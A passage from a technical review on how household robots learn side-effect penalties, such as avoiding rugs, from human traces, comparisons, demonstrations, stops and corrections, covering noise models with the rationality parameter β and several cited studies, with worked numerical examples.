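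Closeness to a rug is still a poor measure of harm. The trace ranks s₂ above s₃, although neither position dirties the rug, and s₀ above s₁, although both do. With a weight of 10 and the values above, pushing the box past the rug through three cells like s₂ would add a penalty of 9, the same as pushing it once over the middle of the rug. The robot might then take an unnecessarily wide detour or, if its slack didn't allow one, have less incentive to avoid the rug.

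A few approvals or severity labels could correct this if the random forest received φ, the missing feature learned from the traces, as an extra input. From one label for each of the four states, the forest could learn that the penalty is 10 when φ is 0.6 or more and zero when it is 0.3 or less. Collecting traces also risks causing the side effect, because they start where the effect is strongest. A clean box or a simulator would be safer for teaching a robot about rugs.

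### How well people taught new features

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach a real robot arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping a cup upright and not passing over a laptop. The expert gave 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of the two harder ones. The researchers trained networks on different numbers of these traces and measured the error on 10,000 random arm positions, many far from any trace.

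Errors generally fell as the number of traces increased, and were far below those of an untrained network. The table and laptop features needed only four traces. The network learned only a rough version of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them. This version improved when the network received only the nine relevant coordinates instead of all 27, so irrelevant inputs were part of the problem.

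They then compared FERL with a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that trained a neural network to infer the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature. FERL got up to ten traces, and the baseline got up to ten demonstrations. FERL learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. Its error also kept falling with more data, while the baseline's error showed no such trend.

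In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on another feature, they gave ten traces for each of the three. The learned features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from an expert's (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. With these features and expert corrections, FERL still learned a more accurate reward than the baseline did from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

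*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach by dropping the assumption that the robot already knows most of the features. The person teaches each feature separately, then gives a few demonstrations to show how much each one matters. For rewards with one, two and three features, FERL received up to ten traces per feature plus one, two and three demonstrations respectively, while the baseline received up to 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations.

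With an expert's traces, FERL was more accurate than the baseline overall, though the baseline produced equally good behaviour when the reward had only one simple feature. With features taught by the 12 participants, FERL had no reliable advantage, because the errors in several features added up. The evidence is therefore stronger for adding one missing feature than for building a reward from nothing. A side-effect penalty fits the first case, since the robot already has a reward for its task and a correction may concern only the rug.

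A badly taught feature can still make the reward worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest repeating the confidence test after training. If the original correction is still hard to explain, the robot should reject the feature or ask for more traces. Before using the feature, the robot could also show the person where the feature's value is high and low.

### Asking which features mattered

If the robot already has the right feature among many others, a person can name it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds two questions to an ordinary comparison. Besides saying which of two options is better, the person says which is better on each feature and which features decided their choice. The method assumes that any feature the person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice.

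The method uses this assumption to create extra training data. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour, they should still prefer it if the two mushrooms swap weights. The method adds a new comparison for each combination of unmentioned features that can be swapped. If the person mentions one of six features, a single answer can produce up to 31 more comparisons.

In simulations with mushrooms, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4, a language model, converted real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

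The researchers then tested the questions on 36 people in three groups of 12. Participants judged mushrooms by a given scoring rule, so the study didn't test whether they could explain their own preferences. The extra questions again led to more accurate rewards than comparisons alone. People who also compared each feature took significantly longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms, but this wasn't true of people who made both kinds of comparison and also wrote a description. Oddly, the longest set of questions seemed to take less effort, but this may be due to differences between participants, since the groups were so small.

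For side effects, the main risk is that people mention only the most obvious harm. Suppose one route crosses a rug and a doormat, the other crosses neither, and the person chooses the second "because of the rug". The swap creates another comparison, in which the preferred route crosses only the doormat and the rejected one crosses only the rug. That preference is correct if dirtying the rug is worse than dirtying the doormat. But the doormat now appears in one preferred route and one rejected route, so the model learns to give it no weight, as it would from lenient approvals. Asking "Did anything else matter?" would reduce this risk.

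Naming a feature also can't help a robot that has no way to represent it. Peng and colleagues assume the system can match the person's words to the right features in its state, and acknowledge that this is difficult in practice. In the box problem without surface types, the answer "because of the rug" would not match any feature.

### What traces can't teach

To give a trace, a person has to know which feature is missing and be able to vary it. Bobu and colleagues point out that someone may know they want the robot to make them comfortable without knowing how to demonstrate comfort. Sharp boundaries are also awkward to teach with a trace, because the feature has to decrease steadily along it. The study's 12 participants knew exactly which features to teach, so it doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature themselves after instinctively pushing the robot.

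The raw data must also contain the information that the feature depends on. In the arm experiments, the robot received the exact positions of the laptop and the other objects. Without the rug's position, a network could only learn from traces to avoid a particular part of the room, and it would keep avoiding that part after someone moved the rug. Even when the data include an object's position, that position needs to vary across the traces. The expert moved the laptop around while giving the traces so that the learned feature would work in new places. Cameras could supply more information, but the researchers hadn't yet extended FERL to images, and its trouble with a few dozen irrelevant coordinates suggests that raw pixels would be much harder.

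If the sensors can't detect what matters, someone has to add a sensor or change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues call changes to the room, such as removing the rug, environment shaping. It works even if the robot can't represent the side effect, and it can eliminate effects that were unavoidable in the original room. But the person still has to recognise the harm and have enough control over the room to change it.

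## Combining formats with a separate noise model for each

People in a household may give a robot several kinds of feedback about the same rug. One person compares routes and prefers the one around the rug, another demonstrates taking a box around it, and a third stops the robot at its edge. To learn one penalty from all three, the robot needs a common way to interpret the feedback and an estimate of how reliable each format is.

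In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A reward function can score a route but not the press of a button, so they map each option to something the robot could do. They call this mapping the grounding.

| Format | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two routes on offer | that route |
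| Demonstration | every route the person could have taken | that route |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's route, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | stop the robot or do nothing | the route so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned route |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | the robot's route, or the route the person expected |
| Instruction, such as "avoid the rug" | every instruction the person might have given | any route that fits the instruction |

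The person chooses option c from the set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summing over all options c′ in C.

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for and r is its total reward. For side effects, r is the task reward minus the side-effect penalty. Scobee and Sastry apply the same formula to whole demonstrated routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select the answers and environments that narrow down a reward.

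Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for a good enough option. They assume only that the person's reward falls short of the best reward by ε on average. The formula gives the distribution over choices that adds no other assumptions, and each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. If two routes differ in reward by 1, a person with β = 1 loses 0.27 on average, and a person with β = 5 loses 0.007.

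### One posterior from three formats

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use these likelihoods:

- **Comparison:** the person prefers route A to route B with probability exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))).
- **Demonstration:** the probability is a product over the steps of the route. Each step contributes exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over the actions b available in s. Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing to choose in the same noisy way.
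- **Stop:** the person sees the planned route ξ and picks the step t at which it should end, with probability exp(βr(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(βr(ξ₀:ₖ)), summing over every possible stopping point k. Here ξ₀:ₜ is the part of the route up to step t.

They score demonstrations step by step because a person whose pushes sometimes slip can't choose a whole route in advance.

If the answers are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply. With a separate β for each format, the robot's updated belief is

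P(r | all answers) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r, β₁) × P(c₂ | r, β₂) × …

Suppose crossing the rug has a total penalty of either 0 or 5, measured in moves, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The detour adds three moves, and finishing the delivery is worth four moves more than standing still. For simplicity, the demonstrator can choose only between the two routes, and the person with the stop button can only press it or not.

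| Answer | Assumed β | Probability if the penalty is 0 | Probability if the penalty is 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the detour in a comparison | 1 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 18.6 |
| Takes the detour in a demonstration | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.731 | 4.0 |
| Stops the robot before the rug | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.622 | 5.2 |

The ratios multiply to about 389, so the robot now assigns a 99.7% probability to the rug mattering. The comparison and the demonstration reveal the same preference, but the comparison counts for much more because the robot assumes that people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when demonstrating.

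The independence assumption is easy to violate. If the household wrongly believes that the box will scratch the rug, that one belief affects all three answers, and the robot counts it three times.

### What one slip does

When a person compares two routes whose rewards differ by 1, they pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if β = 1 and about 0.007 if β = 5.

One answer about which route is worse multiplies the robot's odds by e^β, which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 5. If the robot starts out undecided and a person with β = 1 gives a wrong answer, the robot becomes 73% sure of that answer if it assumes the correct β, but 99.3% sure if it assumes β = 5.

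The error also distorts the balance between formats. Suppose people have a β of 1 in both demonstrations and comparisons, but the robot assumes 5 for demonstrations. One slip in a demonstration then cancels five correct answers to comparisons. A designer may cause this unknowingly by giving every format the same default β, because steering a box under time pressure is harder than pointing at the better of two pictures.

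### Fitting β to known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β helps. To calibrate, they give a person a known reward, such as a number of points for each colour of tile, and ask for feedback that follows it. The robot then finds the β that makes the person's answers most likely. They used four calibration rewards with five answers each, then asked for five answers about a fifth, unknown reward.

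The researchers compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value on 10-by-10 grids with four colours of tile. They measured regret, the share of achievable reward that the robot loses by planning with what it has learned, scaled so that a random policy scores 1.

When simulated people followed the formula, calibration was accurate, with average errors in β of 0.05 to 0.06. When demonstrations, comparisons or stops were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. A default that was too low caused little extra regret.

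They then simulated people with consistent biases, which no value of β describes exactly:

- Myopic people give too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias judge an experience by its most intense moment.
- Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimate it.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias but not under optimism or pessimism. With the first two biases together, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, but it helped only slightly with myopic stops, and that improvement was not significant.

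This is partly because some biases make different rewards look alike. Every candidate reward explained the person's behaviour about equally badly under strong optimism, and about equally well under strong myopia. In both cases the behaviour no longer identifies the reward, so a better β can't recover it.

The user study had seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. To make demonstrations difficult, the researchers ran the interface at six steps per second and had the agent keep sliding if the person didn't press a key in time. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants could see how long each route spent on each colour. For each participant and reward, the researchers fitted β to that person's feedback on the other four rewards, which gave 35 trials.

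| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | much lower regret | 0.0001 |

People answered comparisons almost perfectly, so calibration had little to correct. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from seven people and are not independent. The participants were also following a scoring rule, so the experiment measured how reliably people can express a preference they have just read, which may differ from how reliably they notice a scuff on their own floor.

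β also varies for one person using one format. Metz and colleagues describe feedback as arising in a state that includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts are an example. Calibrating β at the start of the day would overestimate their reliability at the end.

### Why it is safer to underestimate β

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when a good estimate of β isn't available, because the harm from underestimating β is bounded, unlike the harm from overestimating it.

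Suppose first that the person chose the best option under the true reward. That option has the largest term in the sum, so if there are n options, the answer has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward, however low β is. Its probability under a rival reward can't exceed 1, so a low β can reduce the odds of the true reward relative to a rival by a factor of at most n for each correct choice, or 2 in a comparison.

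If a person mistakenly chooses an option that is worse than the best by an amount g, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg). This bound shrinks exponentially toward zero as β rises, so a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward.

In the comparison with a difference of 1, assuming β = 1 for a person whose real value is 5 lowers the probability assigned to a correct answer from 0.993 to 0.73, a factor of 1.4. Assuming β = 5 for a person whose real value is 1 lowers the probability assigned to a wrong answer from 0.27 to 0.007, a factor of 40, even though this person answers wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

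A low β also keeps the robot's beliefs spread over many possible rewards. When β is zero, the person's answer doesn't change those beliefs at all. As β rises, they concentrate on the few rewards under which the person's choice was the best available.

Ghosal and colleagues go further and state that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β, which is too strong. Suppose the rug's true penalty is 1, a rival estimate is 5, and a person who never errs chooses bare floor over the rug. With β = 1, the true penalty gives this answer a probability of 0.73 and the rival gives it 0.99, so the rival fits better because the model treats consistent answers as evidence of a strong preference.

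Underestimating β therefore still has a drawback. In their experiments, when the default β was too low, the robot's routes were about as good as with the fitted value, but its estimates of the reward were less accurate. For side effects, inaccurate estimates are harmless if a clean route exists within the slack. They could matter if the robot has to cross either a doormat or a rug, because a careful person's answers may make both look extremely bad.

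### When comparisons are worth more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on β. With the same β for every format, demonstrations carried more information when people were reliable. Comparisons carried more when people were noisy, even though a comparison is a choice between only two routes and a demonstration is a choice from a very large set.

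Suppose a room has four surfaces, exactly one of which is delicate, and 16 routes of equal length. Four of the routes each avoid one surface and cross the other three, and the remaining 12 cross all four. Crossing the delicate surface has a penalty of 1.

| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a demonstrator avoids the delicate surface | 15% | 91% |
| Information gain from a demonstration | 0.05 bits | 1.69 bits |
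| Information gain from comparing two of the four useful routes | 0.08 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 5, the demonstrator nearly always takes the one route that identifies the delicate surface, but at β = 1 they usually take one of the 12 routes that reveal nothing. A comparison leaves those 12 out, so even a noisy answer is about useful routes. But the robot has to guess which two routes to show, and half the time neither of them avoids the delicate surface. Comparisons would do better relative to demonstrations if there were more useless routes, and worse if there were more surfaces.

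A robot that chooses its own questions therefore uses β twice, once to pick the format and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these uses in simulation. In one test, people were almost random in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10), while the robot assumed 1 for both. Using the correct values to pick the format made a large difference, because the robot could then ask for comparisons. In another test, the robot assumed 10 for every format, while the true values were all 1 or lower, with the highest for demonstrations. The robot still asked mostly for demonstrations, which was reasonable, but it overestimated their reliability, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting them than for picking the format.

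This also qualifies an earlier result by Jeon and colleagues, who found it best to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons later. Their robot treated each answer as a strict constraint, which assumes that people never make mistakes. With noisy demonstrators, it may be better to start with comparisons.

### MAVRL: one reward distribution for four formats

Ghosal and colleagues considered only 1,000 possible rewards, so they could update their beliefs exactly. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rewards represented by a neural network. The network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. A second network estimates long-run values, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. Training adjusts both networks to make all the feedback as likely as possible. Two extra terms in the training objective keep the reward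 distribution close to a broad starting belief and the two networks consistent with each other.

Comparisons and demonstrations use much the same formulas as before. For ratings, the person has a hidden scale with cutpoints ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, and gives a route ξ the rating k with probability

P(k) = F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ)), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and R(ξ) is the route's total reward.

If "acceptable" covers the range from −5 to −1 and the route has a reward of −3, the person calls it acceptable with probability F(2) − F(−2) ≈ 0.76. The cutpoints can be unevenly spaced, so the step from "acceptable" to "poor" can be larger than the step from "good" to "acceptable".

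Stops follow a hazard model, which gives the chance that the person intervenes at step τ if they haven't done so already:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ), summing over the steps t up to τ.

Here Δₜ is how much worse the robot's action at step t was than the best one available, λ is how quick the person is to intervene, and ρ is how long they remember a bad action. Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.5 and the robot crosses a rug once, with Δₜ = 2 at that step. The person stops it immediately with probability 63%. If they don't, the chance is 39% at the next step and 22% at the one after. The model can therefore attribute a late stop to the rug rather than the bare floor beyond it. A trip without a stop counts as evidence that nothing was badly wrong, so it misleads the robot if nobody was watching.

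MAVRL fixes β for each format instead of fitting it. For comparisons, β is 5. For demonstrations, it is 10 on grids and 5 elsewhere. Baur and colleagues note that β could be inferred. These fixed noise settings largely determine the weights between formats, although Baur and colleagues present the method as removing the need to set those weights by hand.

They simulated all the feedback, and in the main tests the method assumed the same noise settings used to generate that feedback. The table gives average scores over ten runs. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. In the first five columns, each format has its own fixed amount of feedback, so "all four" also uses more data than any single format. In the last two, the total number of answers is the same whether they come from one format or four.

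| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four | Best single format, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging a double pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
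| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

Adding formats on top of existing feedback clearly helped on the grids. Splitting a fixed number of answers among all four formats did not help, and on two grids it was much worse than using the best single format. Some pairs did better, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one with the same total number of answers. It therefore makes sense to use all the feedback that people already give, but not to collect every format just to have them all.

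Joint learning also did much better than training a separate reward model for each format and averaging them. Averaging scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the trap grid. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, so an average may reflect those scales more than the evidence.

In the most relevant tests for β, Baur and colleagues gave the method badly wrong noise settings. They first generated comparisons almost at random (β = 0.01) while the method's β for comparisons was set to 5. With all four formats, scores stayed at 90 or above on every grid because the other formats made up for the unreliable comparisons. They then generated demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the method's β for demonstrations was set to 10. Scores fell to 38 on the cliff grid, 50 on the sparse grid and 73 on the trap grid. A designer who can calibrate only one format should therefore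 probably choose demonstrations.

### People who err in a consistent direction

No value of β can fully account for a consistent error, such as always avoiding the same doorway, and more data only makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion it draws from that error.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that applying the formula, with β = 10, to a biased person did far more damage than the bias itself. With a correct model of the bias, the robot could still learn well. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see the larger one beyond it. A robot that assumes the formula concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Similarly, the same person might push a box through a doorway that leads straight onto a rug, and the robot would infer that they don't mind the rug.

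Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that the high β in *Human irrationality* may account for some of the damage. Fitting β to a myopic person lowers it, so the robot gives their demonstrations less weight. When the researchers raised the default β from 1 to 5, the robot did even worse with myopic demonstrations, and when they lowered it to 0.5, much of the gap closed. But a lower β only makes the robot more cautious about the wrong conclusion without leading it to the right one, and it didn't help with optimism.

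Demonstrations can mislead even when the person makes no error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Someone may walk across their own rug every day and still want the robot to go around it. Calibration would rate this person as perfectly reliable. The remedy is to ask people about the robot's behaviour, as comparisons and approvals do.

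### Options the person never had

The formula compares the person's choice with everything they could have chosen, and the robot has to guess what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

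The same can happen with a rug. Suppose a person sees two routes of equal length, one over three rug cells and one over five, and chooses the one over three. They haven't noticed a third route of the same length over three harmless cork tiles. The robot knows about the cork route but not the five-cell one, so it thinks the person chose rug over cork. If it is deciding whether rug cells or cork tiles carry a penalty of 1 each, then with β = 1 the person's choice favours the wrong conclusion, that cork is penalised, by about 20 to 1.

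Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids containing lava. The robot already knew the reward for reaching the goal and had to learn only the weights for lava and time, which makes the problem similar to learning a side-effect penalty. They varied whether the best option was available to the person and how the person's options overlapped with the set the robot assumed. The median loss was zero in every case, so the errors often did no harm. But when the robot's set included a best option that the person lacked and omitted some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the other cases. The person's choice could then be the worst in the robot's set, which led the robot to learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

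They advise assuming a larger set. In the rug example, adding the five-cell route reduces the odds for the wrong conclusion from 20 to 1 to about 10 to 1, because the person also turned down a route with more rug. The robot still favors the wrong conclusion, and it would do better to ask whether the person knew about the cork route. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe policy if a person does something it had treated as impossible, because this shows that its assumptions are wrong.

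Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the robot sets the two options itself, so they are a useful check on demonstrations in a cluttered room.

### How much a small modelling error can cost

No model of people is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and actual choices. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any error limit, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose true reward differs from the one the robot infers by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

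The proof constructs this person to fit the data. They choose actions in a tiny range around each demonstrated action far more often than the assumed model predicts, but only under a reward very different from the one the robot infers. Their choices otherwise match the model, and the average error stays small because the ranges are so narrow. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave like this, since it would mean strongly favouring one exact push while avoiding almost identical ones.

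Their second theorem rules out such people by assuming that choices vary smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if a person prefers bare floor to the rug, raising the rug's penalty must never make them switch to the rug. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average error in the human model, where c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on the reward.

The theorem is reassuring only if c is reasonably large. If none of the person's choices depend on the cork tiles, c is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about the cork penalty. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that breaks the smoothness assumption. They warn that relying on the limit where the assumption fails could lead to very bad inferences without anyone knowing.

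The researchers simulated people who had false beliefs about the environment, were short-sighted or lacked experience. Small errors in modelling these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved step by step from a near-optimal player towards the actual players. These results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A penalty for side effects in a household has an unknown number for every surface and object that matters, and errors in one can hide errors in another.

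### When only the penalty is unknown

Without a known task reward, the robot can't fully separate β from the size of the penalty, because only their product appears in the formula. Someone who answers carelessly but cares a lot about the rug gives the same answers as someone who answers carefully but cares only a little. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates both quantities from comparisons and has to fix part of the reliability scale in advance to tell them apart.

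A known task reward can provide that fixed scale. Suppose a person chooses many times between a route over the rug and a clean one. They choose the clean route 92% of the time when the routes are equally long, and 73% of the time when the clean route is three moves longer. If w is the rug's penalty in moves, the formula gives βw = 2.5 in the first case and β(w − 3) = 1 in the second, so β = 0.5 and w = 5. The first result alone would fit β = 1 and w = 2.5 equally well.

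This works only if the person values a move as much as the task reward does. Someone with time to spare would readily accept three extra moves to avoid a side effect, and the robot would overestimate the penalty. The method also requires people to weigh time against harm. Questions about harm alone avoid that comparison, but they leave out the task reward, which fixes the penalty's scale. A sensible compromise is to ask most questions about harm alone and add a few that trade harm against extra moves.

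With slack, the overall scale of the penalty doesn't affect the plan, so a wrong β may do little harm if all the feedback comes in one format and there are enough answers. A wrong β matters more when the robot combines formats, because the ratio between their β values determines which format prevails when they conflict.

Knowing the task also makes calibration easier. The designer can ask people to deliver the box as fast as possible across an empty room, or to say which of two routes is quicker, instead of teaching them an artificial scoring rule. Any departure from the best answer is then an error, and the robot can fit a β for each format. These tasks measure how well people handle the controls and judge distances, but not how often they overlook a stain, so the designer would still need a few test cases with known damage.

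A penalty also can't be negative, so the robot can't learn to seek out rugs, even from a misleading demonstration. But it can still get the penalties backwards, as in the example with the unnoticed cork route, where it would treat the rug as harmless and penalise the cork.

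## What each format costs and how it biases the penalty

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues made the most direct comparison of feedback formats for learning a side-effect penalty, using their box-pushing and driving problems. They built five 15-by-15 versions of each problem, with different locations for the starting points and harmful areas. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. Simulated people gave up to 7,000 answers in each format, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

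They also tested an idealised format called random query, in which the robot picks a state and action at random and receives the exact penalty. They consider this unrealistic for people, but it shows how well random questions can work when the answers contain no errors.

### When a clean route exists

Corrections needed the fewest answers to reduce side effects. Strict approval and random query greatly reduced them with 500 answers. Lenient approval did worse because the robot never learned about mild harm. Adding more demonstrations didn't always help.

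Corrections needed few answers because the person watches the robot follow its fastest route and so sees any harm on that route on the first trip. A robot that asks random questions may miss the harm. With a three-cell rug, only 12 of the 1,800 possible questions concern it. If the robot asks 100 different questions at random, it has about a 50% chance of missing all 12. If it asks 500, the chance falls to about 2%.

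The correction rule also penalises harmless alternatives to the person's choice, but this did little harm here, probably because the robot collects many correct labels on the same trip. Suppose it pushes the box over seven cells of bare floor without interruption. At the edge of the rug, the person sends it north, and the rule wrongly gives a penalty of 10 to going south over bare floor. Bare floor now has eight labels of 0 and one of 10, so the random forest predicts a penalty of about 1.1. The robot still takes a 13-move detour over bare floor, because the detour's learned penalty is about 14, compared with 38 for a 10-move route that crosses three rug cells.

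Learning from demonstrations can stall because repeating one adds no new information. A hundred demonstrations of the same ten-move route give 1,000 labels for only ten state-action pairs. Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that the robot gets too few examples of harmful actions, and that the person's route may be longer than the robot's slack allows. Demonstrations were still better than no feedback.

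The number of answers needed in a real home could be very different, because the random forest had to learn penalties for only six combinations of features in the box problem and at most eight in the driving problem. The errors that remained after thousands of answers are more informative than these counts, because they can't be due to a shortage of data.

### When every route does harm

The researchers then changed the box problem so that no route to the goal stayed on clean floor. Most formats performed about as well as before, but strict approval did worse because it doesn't show which harm is smaller.

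Demonstrations caught up with the other formats. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't explain this result, but one possible reason is that a demonstrator who can't avoid harmful surfaces has to cross some of them, which gives the robot labels for surfaces that a careful person would otherwise never touch.

A designer therefore needs to know whether a clean route is likely to exist before choosing a format.

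### Where the answers come from

Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped how often each format produced feedback in different parts of the driving problem. Random query and both kinds of approval covered the most states, because the robot chose its questions at random. Corrections and demonstrations gave feedback on states along a route, so consecutive answers were often about similar situations.

Robots that explored on their own had the narrowest coverage. At each step, they took a random action with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and otherwise followed the primary policy. A simulator gave them the exact penalty for each action. All three strategies performed similarly, and when harm was unavoidable, they did about as well as random query.

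The researchers suggest that exploration worked because the robots stayed near the primary policy's route, where information about harm was most needed. Covering the area near that route can therefore matter more than broad coverage, but that area changes when a robot replans.

Exploration needs no human supervision during training, but someone still has to put the right penalties into the simulator. A designer who didn't realise that rugs mattered would probably leave them out of the simulator's penalties too. A robot exploring a real house would have to cause harm to learn about it. The comparison also favours exploration because the robots learned exactly how severe each effect was, information that people giving approvals, corrections or demonstrations did not provide.

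### Pairs of formats

The 2024 preprint of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* repeated the comparison on new simulated tasks. In one, a robot crossed a city where driving on grass was mild harm and driving on wet grass was severe. In another, it moved through a room of vases, where breaking one on carpet was mild and breaking one on a hard floor was severe. Side effects were unavoidable in both. In a third task, the robot pushed a box through hazard zones but could avoid all harm by wrapping the box first, which took one extra step.

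When feedback was limited, corrections again worked best on all three tasks. Demonstrations were less effective, and approvals needed more answers. Adding severity labels to approvals made little difference, which is surprising because strict approval had done worse in the 2022 study when harm was unavoidable. The two studies used different tasks and planning methods, so it's still unclear how much severity labels help.

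Comparisons were also weak on their own, and the way the robot recorded them is a likely cause. The person picked the safer of two actions, and the robot labelled that action harmless and the other severely harmful. If both were equally safe or unsafe, the person had to pick one at random.

Suppose one action in ten is harmful, and the robot draws two at random for each question. In 100 questions:

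- About 81 pairs contain two harmless actions, and one of them gets a false penalty.
- About 18 pairs contain one harmful action, and both labels are correct.
- About one pair contains two harmful actions, and one of them is wrongly labelled harmless.

About 81 of the 100 penalties therefore fall on harmless actions. Harmless actions get a penalty 45% of the time and harmful ones 95%, so a classifier that predicts the more common label could still tell them apart with enough data. With only a few answers, bare floor could easily look harmful by chance. If both actions push the box over the same rug, the answer provides no information about the rug. Letting people answer "neither does harm" or "both do harm" would avoid these false labels.

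Approvals and comparisons both improved when combined with corrections, with or without severity labels. Combining plain approvals with severity-labelled ones still required many answers, probably because both rely on the same kind of question. Corrections add different information because they show what goes wrong on the robot's own route.

The order of the formats also mattered. The robot did better with demonstrations before corrections on the box-pushing task, but with corrections first on the vase task. Order should make no difference if the robot trains one forest on all the labels at the end. It can matter if early answers affect which questions the robot asks next, or if a later answer replaces an earlier one about the same action.

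The box and vase tasks also had different features and actions, so the reversal doesn't show that demonstrations should come first whenever harm is avoidable. The researchers conclude that it is often infeasible to work out the best order in advance.

The preprint also reports a test of gaze feedback, which requires no deliberate answer, using an Atari game with recorded eye movements. The robot labels an action acceptable if its outcome lies where the person is looking, and unacceptable otherwise. This rule would be risky for side effects, because someone who sees a vase about to fall will probably look at it, and the robot would then label the action acceptable.

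### How much work people reported

The number of answers is a poor measure of human effort. A person giving corrections may watch dozens of harmless moves before intervening once, while a person giving approvals judges only the actions the robot asks about. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore also considers time per answer and mental workload. It describes yes-or-no ratings as quick and easy, but notes that a robot needs more of them because each carries less information.

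In the 2026 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, 30 people tried four formats with a robot arm that delivered objects across a table:

- For approvals, they watched a simulated action and clicked yes or no.
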